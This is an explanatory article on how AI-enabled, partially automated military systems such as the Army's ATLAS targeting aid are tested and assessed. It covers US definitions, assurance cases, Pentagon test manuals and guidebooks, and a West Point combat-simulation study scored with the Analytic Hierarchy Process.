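# Evaluating partially automated military systems that use artificial intelligence

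## Partially automated systems and what it means to evaluate one

In a partially automated military system, software performs some functions of a task and a person performs or approves the others. The software may mark possible targets in a camera image for a gunner to check, or steer a vehicle while someone watches. It may also be a decision aid, which gathers information or proposes options for a commander, who then decides. Many such systems are now AI-enabled, meaning an AI model does at least part of the work. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Evaluating a partially automated system means judging whether the software and its operators, working as a human-machine team, do the job well enough for a military to field the system, or hand it to its units.

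On the US Army's M1 Abrams tank, the commander scans for threats, picks one and swings the turret toward it. The gunner then lays the crosshairs on the target, chooses the weapon, tells the ballistic computer which ammunition is in use, measures the range with a laser and fires. The crew repeats this sequence for each target. In October 2020, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, the Army showed reporters the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), a prototype meant to shorten the sequence. ATLAS uses aided target recognition, which is software that marks or labels possible targets in sensor data for a person to confirm.

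C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes how a partially automated targeting system for tanks works. An infrared sensor on top of the turret rotates continuously, and a machine-learning algorithm searches its images for threats. Pictures of the objects it flags appear along the left side of a touchscreen. When the operator taps one, the gun swings onto that object, and the fire-control software recommends ammunition and a setting such as a burst or a single shot. The operator can accept the recommendation, change it or break off. When a reporter for the trade publication Breaking Defense (2020) tapped a group of dummy infantry, the software recommended a burst of shells fuzed to explode in the air among them. For a vehicle, it recommended one armor-piercing round. The crew still decides whether the object is a threat and whether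 the firing solution is right, and it still controls the trigger. It also has to stay trained in the manual procedure in case the system breaks down.

### Four functions and how far software performs each

Engineers long described automation on a single scale of ten levels, running from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone. ATLAS has no obvious place on that scale because its software does nearly all the searching and none of the firing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

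| Function | Manual crew | Crew with ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Commander and gunner scan through their sights | A rotating sensor scans continuously; the operator can search as well |
| Analyzing it | The crew spots an object and judges whether it is a threat | The algorithm flags objects; the operator judges whether each is a threat |
| Selecting an action | The commander picks the target, the gunner the ammunition | The operator picks the target; software proposes ammunition and firing mode |
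| Carrying it out | The gunner aims, measures the range and fires | Software points the gun; the operator fires |

The division of work between the operator and the software can change during development. The Army planned to add an algorithm that would rank the flagged targets by the danger they pose and show the operator which to deal with first. The software would then do more of the third function, but the operator would still pull the trigger.

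Parasuraman and colleagues proposed the scheme as a guide to design, and their main criteria for a good design concern the operator. Automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so a designer should ask how it affects the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision are secondary criteria. The effects on the operator are unsettled for ATLAS. The Army hoped that such aids would let one soldier do the work of both commander and gunner. The Breaking Defense reporter doubted this because feeds from drones, ground robots and satellites might need a crew member whose whole job is to make sense of them. If that is right, the time the aid saves on gunnery goes to another task, and a test of gunnery alone would not show the extra work.

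In the debate over regulating weapons, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) also support a function-by-function view. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, they argue that autonomy is a property of particular capabilities, such as navigation or target identification, and that reviewers should list and assess these one by one. They add that reviewers must also examine how the capabilities interact, because an error in one can cause errors in others.

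### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

US policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, cue the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. ATLAS, as the Army showed it in 2020, is semi-autonomous because a person picks each target.

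A "specific target group" is, for example, a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft; a model of tank is too broad. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* tests this definition with a hypothetical case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks believed to have belonged to the formation. The article also points out that a system's category depends as much on operating procedure as on engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself, but in the field an operator has made the final decision to engage. Test results therefore apply to the mode of use tested, and an evaluator who tests a drone with an operator approving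 every strike learns little about how it would perform without that approval.

The definitions may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. No updated text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the definitions here are from 2023. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text discusses future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

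The directive covers only weapons, so it excludes unarmed vehicles and can also exclude a decision aid that suggests targets to headquarters staff. Conn and colleagues warn that such an aid can escape scrutiny because humans remain in charge, even as its use leads to many more civilian deaths. A system's legal category is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it needs.

### Performance and effectiveness

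Analysts distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. Measures of performance describe how well a system performs its function, such as the share of vehicles it detects or the seconds between detection and firing. Measures of effectiveness describe how far the system helps a unit achieve its mission, such as the losses the unit avoids or the time it needs to reach an objective.

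The Army's best-known figure for ATLAS is a measure of performance. In the official video *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, Thompson (2020) presents the system as letting a crew engage three targets in the time it normally takes to engage one. Officials at Aberdeen declined to tell reporters how much faster it was than an ordinary crew. There is reason to expect speed to matter for the mission because, as Breaking Defense noted, the crews that spotted their opponents and shot first in past tank battles have usually been the ones to survive. But it is an assumption that faster engagement leads to more surviving tanks, and it can be wrong.

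Suppose, as an invented example, that four enemy vehicles are in a crew's sector. Working by hand, the crew needs 15 seconds for each, or 60 seconds in all. With the aid, it needs 5 seconds for each, the advertised threefold gain, or 20 seconds in all. But suppose the algorithm also flags eight rocks and wrecks, and the operator takes 5 seconds to inspect and dismiss each one. That adds 40 seconds, so clearing the sector still takes 60 seconds. Time per engagement has fallen by two thirds, but the crew is exposed to enemy fire for just as long. If the algorithm also misses a fifth vehicle that an unaided crew would have found, the aided crew is worse off.

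When a soldier using a virtual prototype of ATLAS selected a picture of a possible threat, the system moved the soldier's sensor view to that object. This should speed up the engagement, but soldiers could easily lose track of where they had been scanning before, as Snyder (2021) reported in *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities*. Timing the engagement from the moment the soldier taps the picture would capture the time saved, but not the fact that nobody is still searching the earlier area. The developers added a function that returns the view to its earlier position, and soldiers used it extensively in the next round of tests. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony, Okano and colleagues start from the concern that how an aid's cues look and are delivered may also affect decision making.

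People who make claims about these systems often don't say which kind of measure they are using. In December 2025 an executive of the arms maker BAE Systems, which was about to try target recognition on the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle, said that the human-machine team "always wins" in tests of soldiers with and without the aid (Breaking Defense, *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs*, 2025). This could mean that aided soldiers found more targets, that they found them sooner, or that their side won more simulated battles. Only the last would be evidence about effectiveness.

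### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, to find faults and check that the design meets its requirements. Operational testing has typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. US policy requires both for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, under conditions that include an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures.

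Operational testing assesses whether a unit with the system accomplishes its mission (operational effectiveness) and whether ordinary units can use and sustain the system (suitability). Suitability includes reliability, training, maintenance and the fit with the vehicle and its crew. A system can have one of these qualities without the other. For example, a version of ATLAS that won most of its engagements but needed an engineer beside the crew to keep the algorithm running would be effective but unsuitable.

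The Department of Defense defines failure broadly enough to cover the whole human-machine team, including human error and faulty interaction between person and machine as well as software bugs, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. Under this definition, reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, so a weapon that avoids unintended engagements by never firing does not meet the standard.

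By these definitions, the public evidence on ATLAS is early. From August 2020, small groups of soldiers tried the system, mostly on a virtual-reality copy of the display and controls. By late October 44 soldiers had taken part, and none had fired live ammunition. The Army called these sessions soldier touch points and said they were not a formal developmental test. They were meant to collect opinions on the interface while it was still easy to change. For safety, the crew station was in a separate vehicle connected to the gun by cables, and C4ISRNET called it cavernous compared with the inside of an Abrams. Feedback from that station can improve the touchscreen, but it is weak evidence on whether a crew could use it in the cramped turret of a moving vehicle.

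An advantage of laboratory sessions over field trials is that every soldier sees exactly the same image. John Graybeal, a psychologist at the Army center that develops the sensors, told Snyder that in the field a passing cloud can change the task between one soldier and the next, and few soldiers take part. Laboratory sessions are less realistic, which the Army partly addressed in 2022, when soldiers used ATLAS for five weeks in force-on-force experiments, in which units maneuver against a live opponent. The public description in DVIDS's *Project Convergence 2022* (2023) credits the system with a wide range of target acquisition, tracking and reporting capabilities. It gives no scores and no comparison with crews that lacked the aid, so outsiders still do not know how the system affected the mission.

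### The Army's search for an analytic framework

By January 2022, the Army was expecting many kinds of AI-enabled systems and wanted a common way to assess them. That month its DEVCOM Analysis Center, the Army's largest in-house analysis organization, signed a five-year cooperative agreement with the Kostas Research Institute at Northeastern University in Boston. *Collaborative agreement propels Army analysis of artificial intelligence* (Hutchison, 2022) describes the goal as an analytic framework for evaluating automated or partially automated systems that use AI. The Army calls this field AI/AA, for artificial intelligence and assistive automation. Assistive automation helps a person with a task without taking over all of it.

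The agreement has six objectives:

- mission effectiveness analysis
- an ontology for decision making, that is, a formal vocabulary for the elements of a decision and the relations among them
- automatic target recognition
- human systems integration, the fit between equipment and the people who operate it
- resilience against cyberattack and electronic warfare
- assessment of autonomous maneuver and mobility

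Nine universities were to share the research on assessment techniques, and government analysts would build those techniques into frameworks for Army use. The intended product was a single integrated set of metrics for the effectiveness of AI/AA in different conditions and environments. "Environment" here includes the electromagnetic surroundings as well as the physical layout.

The main difficulty is integrating the measures. For a system like ATLAS, one research group might measure how the detection rate falls in fog, another how well the operator stays attentive, and a third how jamming affects the link between sensor and screen. The results come in different units and from different experiments. An integrated set of measures would let an analyst trace how a drop in detection affects the crew's response and then the battle, and determine under which conditions the system is still worth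 having.

Little of the programme's output is public. Northeastern University's *Faculty and Students Participate in Technical Exchange Meeting* describes a two-day meeting in the programme's second year between four project teams and Army master gunners, the service's senior gunnery experts, at Fort Moore in Georgia. One team was working on how wind, regional differences in gravity and sensors outside the vehicle affect the calculated probability of a hit. Another was measuring how accurately people place an aiming mark on a target under varying conditions, to build a computational model of it. Both projects are components of a framework, and both deal mainly with the performance of a single gunner. The programme does not appear to have published an integrated set of metrics, and its five years end in January 2027.

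*An Analytic Framework for Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Automation* (Mitchell, Sheffield and colleagues, 2023), a study from the US Military Academy at West Point, uses nearly the same vocabulary. In the study, combat simulation helps score command decision aids. The published record does not link this work to the Northeastern agreement. For now, anyone who has to turn test results into a judgement must rely on such studies and on official test manuals.

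## Frameworks that connect test results to a judgement

Using a measure of performance, such as a detection rate, to judge whether to field a system requires an argument that connects the two. This argument usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured set of claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that links the evidence to the claims. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) reports that safety and cybersecurity engineers use assurance cases routinely, and that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEEE, prefer them for engineered systems in general. Tate works at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon.

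### How an assurance case works

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the steps for building an assurance case. An analyst starts with a top-level claim, such as that the system is safe or fit for a certain mission, and splits it into sub-claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence. The evidence can come from tests, simulations, design documents or mathematical proofs about the software. The analyst records why each piece supports its sub-claim, then looks for "defeaters", which are facts that would break the argument if true, and answers each one. It is best to build the case alongside the system, while a gap in the argument can still lead to another test or a design change.

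Test results come from the particular images, crews and weather in the test, but the claim they support is about use in the field. Every assurance case therefore needs an argument that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use in the respects that affect the result.

Tate gives an example from medicine in which this step failed. AI systems for reading medical images helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. For this reason, Tate includes the operators in the definition of a trustworthy system. The system must dependably do its job and avoid doing harm when people use it correctly, and the people it is meant to work with must dependably use it correctly.

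### A worked example: a target-recognition aid

In a hypothetical example, an aid for tank crews works like ATLAS. The claim is that in open country, a crew with the aid finds more of the enemy vehicles within two kilometers than a crew without it. Two sub-claims support this claim.

- **The software marks at least 90 percent of the vehicles.** Testers ran it on images of 600 vehicles that the developers had never seen. It marked 558, or 93 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for images of this kind is between about 91 and 95 percent.
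- **The crew keeps searching and finds many of the vehicles that the software misses.** In a simulator, aided crews found 60 percent of the missed vehicles. Crews without the aid found 90 percent of all vehicles in the same scenes.

The claim holds on these numbers, because the software and crew together find 0.93 + (0.07 × 0.60) = 0.972, or about 97 percent, of the vehicles, while the unaided crew finds 90 percent.

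The weakest step is the inference from the test images to the battlefield. Suppose all 600 test vehicles were parked in the open on a range, but an enemy would cover its vehicles with camouflage nets. If the software marks only 70 percent of netted vehicles and the crew still finds 60 percent of the rest, the total share found falls to 88 percent. Crews who have used the aid for months may also search less carefully than crews in a simulator. If they find only 30 percent of what the software misses, the total is 79 percent. The aid would then make detection worse if an unaided crew could find 85 percent of netted vehicles, even though both measurements were correct.

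Sub-claims can also depend on each other. In this example, the simulator crews worked with software that missed 7 vehicles in 100. Their behavior is poor evidence of how a crew would search with software that missed 30 in 100, so testers would have to repeat the crew trial, as well as run the software on new images, to support the original claim again. Narrowing the claim to vehicles without camouflage would take less work, but the argument would then need a new sub-claim, with its own evidence, that the crew knows when to stop relying on the aid.

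### Carrying results over to untested conditions

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), an IDA roadmap for testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, treats this step from tested to untested conditions as a core challenge. Aerospace engineers are confident they know which factors drive an aircraft's flight performance, so they can test a few combinations and estimate the results in between. Testers of a machine-learning model lack that confidence. They vary the factors they think matter, but the model may be responding to something else that occurred alongside those factors in its training data. The invented tank aid, for example, might have learned to spot the churned earth around parked vehicles.

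Porter and colleagues propose finding out how the system makes decisions, either from its design or from data on its behavior, and checking that explanation before using it to predict untested cases. Testers need fewer measurements when they understand a system better. For example, a pressure mine and a mine that combines several sensors both decide whether something is a valid target, but everyone understands what sets off the pressure mine. This kind of understanding requires access to the software. They recommend that the government secure rights to the decision software and its data, because companies' proprietary claims have already prevented testers from seeing how some otherwise transparent systems work.

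The roadmap's other challenges are to measure whether decisions were good, diagnose what caused them, make tests realistic but safe, catch unexpected behavior when systems and people interact, and judge how easily an adversary could exploit the system. Test design starts with a list of the decisions that the software makes in each task, such as setting a goal, interpreting the situation or choosing the next action. As in the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, a single label for the whole system, such as "partially autonomous", is too coarse because different kinds of decision need different tests.

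There was also a practical reason for precise definitions. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI, none said they did, but the center itself counted several hundred.

### One argument in place of separate reviews

The Pentagon already reviews systems for performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics, but separate offices do the reviews and use different terms. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how these reviews can miss a fault. Penetration testers look for familiar software flaws in a robot, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously, so an unsafe robot can pass both reviews.

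Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, propose a single assurance case for all the reviews. Its top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks for as long as it is in service. The work has three phases:

- **Prepare.** Developers describe the mission need, the system and its scope. They define the claims and decide which evidence will count and how reviewers will accept the case.
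- **Establish.** Assessors test the system, developers fix what the tests reveal, and assessors check the fixes. This repeats until the reviewers accept the top-level claim.
- **Maintain.** After fielding, the responsible staff monitor the system. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when they find a risk that nobody had anticipated.

Acceptance under this scheme is conditional, so if enemy units began to use a new kind of netting, the case for the hypothetical tank aid would have to be reopened even if nobody had changed the software. The scheme could also save time because several offices could use the same test report. However, Kapusta and colleagues do not apply it to an actual system, and they acknowledge that programmes will need more detail to use it.

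### The Pentagon manual for operational testing

Official guidance came later. In 2023 a National Academies committee that had studied how the Air Force tests AI recommended that the service put a senior leader in charge of improving its AI testing. In December 2024 the Department of Defense issued its first department-wide rules for operational tests of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

The manual separates tests of the AI model from tests of the complete system. Testing of the model alone "may include" tracking its performance in training and under attack, among other things. For the complete system, testers must evaluate how the model interacts with the other components and with the human-machine team, verify its behavior in operational test cases, and work out the consequences of errors. So a high score for the model cannot replace a test of the complete system. The manual also has rules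 on datasets, mainly to keep some test data away from the developers.

For the human-machine team, testers must evaluate at least the following:

- What are the system and its operator meant to do together, how, and what might stop them?
- Is the system easy to use?
- How often does it do its tasks correctly, how often does it do something unintended, how fast does it respond, and how much work can it handle?
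- Can the user predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance?
- Is there confidence between the user and the system?
- Can the user recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent a bad outcome?
- Do users have the instructions and resources to operate and maintain it?
- Is the human-machine team as a whole effective and suitable?

Most of these items can be tested directly. To see whether users recognize unexpected behavior, testers could make the tank aid start flagging rocks halfway through a trial and record how long the gunner takes to notice. The item on confidence is weaker, because a crew that trusts a bad aid would satisfy it even though that trust is part of the problem. The relevant measure is calibrated reliance, meaning that people rely on the system only where it is dependable.

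The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a sequence of choices by trial and error. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, because its test procedures are the most mature. The exclusion of generative AI is not entirely consistent, because test plans must also allow for "hallucinations", a fault mainly of generative models. The exclusion matters because the military already uses these models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that US Central Command has used Anthropic's Claude to generate and rank targets. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can also waive testing requirements that are not in statute, so even systems within the manual's scope may be exempt from parts of it.

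The manual does not seem to have changed since 2024. In July 2026, the Department of War's (formerly the Department of Defense's) official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still gave the original date and no amendment. A revision may be coming, because the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

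### Two guidebooks and a four-part scheme

In 2025 the Pentagon published two guidebooks on developmental testing, one for autonomous systems and one for AI-enabled systems. Guidebooks explain how testers should do what manuals require, according to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center.

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook is of limited use for partially automated systems because its scope excludes the automation of tasks in human-operated systems and decision aids that do not physically act. It therefore doesn't cover a targeting aid in a crewed tank or a planning aid at headquarters, though its advice on assurance cases would still work for either.

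Both kinds of aid fit better under the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), but it leaves the problems specific to testing generative AI to later editions. A headquarters aid built on a language model therefore falls outside the manual and the autonomy guidebook, and the AI guidebook contains only general advice for testing it.

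The AI guidebook also summarizes a scheme from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office that divides testing into four overlapping areas:

- **Model testing** measures the AI component's correctness, and also qualities such as its robustness and bias.
- **Systems integration testing** adds the component to the larger system in small steps, because parts that work separately can behave unexpectedly together.
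- **Human-systems integration testing** examines whether people can use the system effectively and safely.
- **Operational testing** covers any test under realistic mission conditions. The office wants this to begin during development and continue after fielding.

The human-systems part is more specific than the manual. It names 13 concepts and recommends an action for each. For instance, it recommends that testers find out whether users know the system's limits and whether their reliance on it matches its performance across different conditions, which would identify the crew that trusts a bad aid. It also recommends judging training on representative troops, not on engineers or specially selected crews, and measuring workload during unusually busy periods as well as normal ones. Some of this is hard to carry out. The office found no ready-made way to measure the quality of a system's explanations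 or the unexpected behavior that arises when several systems and people interact.

### British, NATO and Chinese practice

Britain has relied on assurance cases for longer. Its defense safety standard, Def Stan 00-56, requires contractors to produce a safety case, which is an assurance case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A named official then has to accept the remaining risk, which must be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. This rule gives a different threshold for each system. It applies to harm, not to whether a system is useful enough to field. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on how its staff should put the ministry's five ethical principles for AI into practice.

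NATO has agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability and governability, and its revised 2024 AI strategy calls for an alliance-wide testing network. The principles and the strategy set aims, but member states still run their own tests and decide what to field.

No Chinese counterpart to the American manual appears to be public. Outsiders rely largely on articles by Chinese military researchers. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of these articles in 2024 and found that the researchers saw testing and evaluation as one of the weaknesses in their military's adoption of AI. Such articles show researchers' concerns, but not how the Chinese military tests a system before fielding it.

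### What the American frameworks have in common

The American documents agree more about what to test than about what counts as passing.

| Framework | What testers evaluate | Who sets the threshold | How evidence from different stages comes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | The decisions software makes in each task, and the mission outcome | Nobody in advance; tests show where the system works well and badly | A checked account of how the system decides, used to predict untested cases |
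| Kapusta and colleagues | The system within its defined scope, throughout its service life | Developers set the criteria; stakeholders accept or reject the case | One argument that draws on every review |
| Department of Defense manual | The model, the integrated system and the human-machine team | The official process that sets the system's requirements | Testers use all relevant data from contractors, earlier tests and simulations |
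| Four-part scheme, as summarized by the Department of Defense | The model, its integration, its users and the mission | System requirements and mission objectives; after fielding, testers and users set limits that trigger action | Repeated tests, with integration results feeding an assurance case |

The differences in the last column matter most when results conflict. If the tank aid does well in laboratory tests and badly in a small field trial, for example, the manual requires testers to use both sets of data but has no rule for weighing them. An assurance case has no formula either, but the analyst must write down why one result should count for more, and a reviewer can dispute the reason. The drawback of letting developers set the criteria is that they gain from a lenient standard. Kapusta and colleagues partly address this drawback by having developers fix the criteria during preparation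 and leaving acceptance to others.

### How much evidence is enough

Critics often object that these frameworks list topics without saying how much evidence is enough, and they are largely right. Kapusta and colleagues state that their process does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk, and the manual gives no pass marks. The autonomy guidebook acknowledges that it is hard to assess how much overall confidence an assurance case justifies. Two teams could therefore follow the same framework, gather very different amounts of evidence and both report that they had complied.

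One objection to setting a single threshold for test results is that it could not suit every mission. Tate argues that the required confidence depends on the possible benefits and risks, and on who is deciding what. Approving a prototype for testing on a closed range takes less evidence than approving it for combat units. The AI guidebook also warns that setting evaluation criteria in a contract too early can hinder machine-learning development, in which engineers try several models before they know what is achievable.

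The reply explains why a general framework contains no numbers, but someone still has to choose them for each system before the decisive test. After that, part of the objection has a mathematical answer. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below a given limit, testers need enough failure-free trials to push this chance below 5 percent:

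| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

An aid that suggests where a drone should look next might be acceptable with a failure rate of 1 in 10, because a wrong suggestion wastes only a few seconds. If a failure means marking a friendly vehicle as an enemy, a commander may demand a rate of 1 in 1,000, and demonstrating that takes about a hundred times as many trials.

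But the calculation covers only conditions like those of the trials. Three thousand successes against vehicles in the open would reveal little about how the system performs against vehicles under nets. There is no comparable formula for how closely the trial conditions resemble those of real use. According to the AI guidebook, there are few metrics for how well a dataset matches the expected operating environment, so early in development testers will probably have to rely on expert judgement.

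Porter and colleagues suggest an approach, modeled on medical training, for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. The military would certify the least risky function first and field it under supervision, as a hospital does with a medical resident. During exercises and operations, the system would record what it would have done with its riskier functions, and testers would use those records to decide whether to allow the next function. For example, a tank crew could start with an aid that only marks vehicles. The software would also rank the vehicles by threat without showing the crew, and testers would compare its rankings with the crew's choices.

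## Combat simulation and weighted scoring

A combat simulation is a computer model of a battle, with rules for how units move, detect one another, shoot and take losses. Analysts can use it to produce measures of effectiveness for a system that no unit has yet, by running the same battle many times with and without the system. In 2023 Mitchell and colleagues did this for an AI decision aid at a battalion headquarters, with support from the Army's DEVCOM Analysis Center. Few such evaluations are public. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, attribute the shortage of published tests of AI planning systems to security rules and company secrecy.

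### The simulated battalion attack

In the West Point scenario, set in 2030, a friendly (Blue) battalion has to clear a village defended by the enemy (Red) so that Blue's brigade can seize an airstrip. In the written story, an intelligence officer uses the aid to map the enemy's likely positions, and two operations officers use it to try out plans. An assistant intelligence officer then arranges reconnaissance to suit the chosen plan.

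To define success, the team consulted 32 military and civilian experts in focus groups. It used their answers to build a hierarchy of objectives, with mission effectiveness at the top and measurable quantities such as friendly losses at the bottom.

The team then built the battle in OneSAF (One Semi-Automated Forces), an Army simulation with computer-generated forces. In the baseline version, two of Blue's companies move into supporting positions and a third attacks the village. Chance affects each simulated battle, so the team ran this version and one with the modelled aid 30 times each.

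### Turning judgements into weights

The runs produce numbers in different units, such as casualties and minutes. To combine them into one score, the team used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which T. L. Saaty developed at the University of Pennsylvania between 1971 and 1975. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987) explains that experts compare two items at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), where 3 means moderately more important and 5 means strongly more important. If casualties score 3 against time, time automatically scores 1/3 against casualties.

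Suppose, as an invented case, that an expert thinks losses matter 3 times as much as time and 5 times as much as enemy killed, and that time matters 3 times as much as enemy killed:

| | Losses | Time | Enemy killed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Time | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Enemy killed | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of this matrix, scaled to add up to 1. With only three items, taking the cube root of each row's product and dividing it by the sum of the three cube roots gives the same answer. The row products are 15, 1 and 1/15, and their cube roots are 2.47, 1 and 0.41. Dividing each cube root by their sum, 3.87, gives weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10.

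The method also checks whether the judgements fit together. Here they don't quite fit, because 3 × 3 = 9, so a perfectly consistent expert would have said that losses matter 9 times as much as enemy killed, not 5. For a consistent matrix of three items, the largest eigenvalue is exactly 3. For this one it is

(1 × 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105) / 0.637 ≈ 3.039.

The consistency index is (3.039 − 3) / (3 − 1) ≈ 0.019. Dividing by 0.58, the average index for random judgements about three items, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.03. Saaty advises experts to revisit their judgements if the ratio is well above 0.10, so this set passes. If the expert had said that enemy killed matters 5 times as much as losses, the judgements would be circular and the ratio would be about 1.6. The check only detects contradictions, so an expert's judgements can pass if they are consistent but poor.

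Finally, the analyst converts each measure to a common scale, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. A battle that scores 40 for losses, 60 for time and 50 for enemy killed gets a total of 0.64 × 40 + 0.26 × 60 + 0.10 × 50, or about 46. The West Point team did the same with its own measures and weights, on scales from 1 to 100.

### Results of the 60 runs

| | Without aid: mean (median) | With aid: mean (median) |
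|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness score | 39.6 (39.9) | 43.7 (39.7) |
| Friendly losses | 238 (237) | 233 (238) |
| Enemy killed | 112 (108) | 106 (106) |
| Minutes to reach mission goals | 359 (365) | 353 (347) |
| Minutes before Red detected Blue | 580 (578) | 569 (567) |
| Minutes for Blue to detect Red | 451 (453) | 449 (451) |
| Minutes from sensor to shooter | 11 (2.99) | 7.7 (2.86) |

Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the aid generally improved mission effectiveness, though they called the difference small. The mean score rose by 4 points, but the median fell slightly. The mean time from sensor to shooter fell by 3.3 minutes while the median barely changed, which suggests that the modelled aid mainly shortened the longest delays. Some of the gain in the means came from a few very slow engagements.

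Two measures got worse, which the team attributes to Blue being faster. A faster force meets the enemy sooner, so it is detected sooner, and it spends less time at the objective, so it has less time to shoot. Both changes counted as losses of effectiveness on the scoring scales, even though the mission was to clear a village, which doesn't require killing as many defenders as possible.

Chance could easily account for the difference in friendly losses. The study reports no significance test, so the following is a rough calculation from its published percentiles and not one of its results. Without the aid, losses ranged from 180 near the best end of the 30 runs to 303 near the worst. With it, they ranged from 172 to 301. These are 5th and 95th percentiles, so if losses follow a roughly normal distribution, the standard deviations are about 37 and 39. The standard error of the difference between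 the two means is then

√(37²/30 + 39²/30) ≈ 10.

The observed difference of 5 losses is half of one standard error, so the runs are compatible with anything from about 25 fewer losses to 15 more. By the same calculation, the drop in enemy killed is about 1.6 standard errors. The evidence that the aid reduced enemy losses is therefore a little stronger than the evidence that it reduced friendly ones, but neither is convincing. The team would have needed about 900 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 losses.

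The same is not possible for the total score, because the team did not score each run. It used the scales to convert the means of all the measures into one total score, the medians into another, and so on. The score of 84.6 for the favorable end of the range with the aid therefore describes a battle in which every measure goes well at once, which may not have happened in any of the 30 runs.

### What stood in for the AI

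OneSAF has no easy way to connect an outside algorithm, so the team ran the battles without AI and simulated the aid's supposed effects. They gave Blue current information on the enemy and the terrain, and told one company to carry out reconnaissance and another to give more support. They also raised Blue's speed setting from 4.15 to 88.99 km/h, reasoning that better-informed commanders can move their units sooner.

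The study therefore assumed the benefit it set out to measure. The simulated aid could not make mistakes, whereas a real one could misreport the enemy's position or send a company down a blocked road. The comparison also mixes the effects of the aid with those of ordinary tactics, since a commander can order reconnaissance without any software. The 60 runs estimate how more reconnaissance, more support and a higher speed limit affect one attack.

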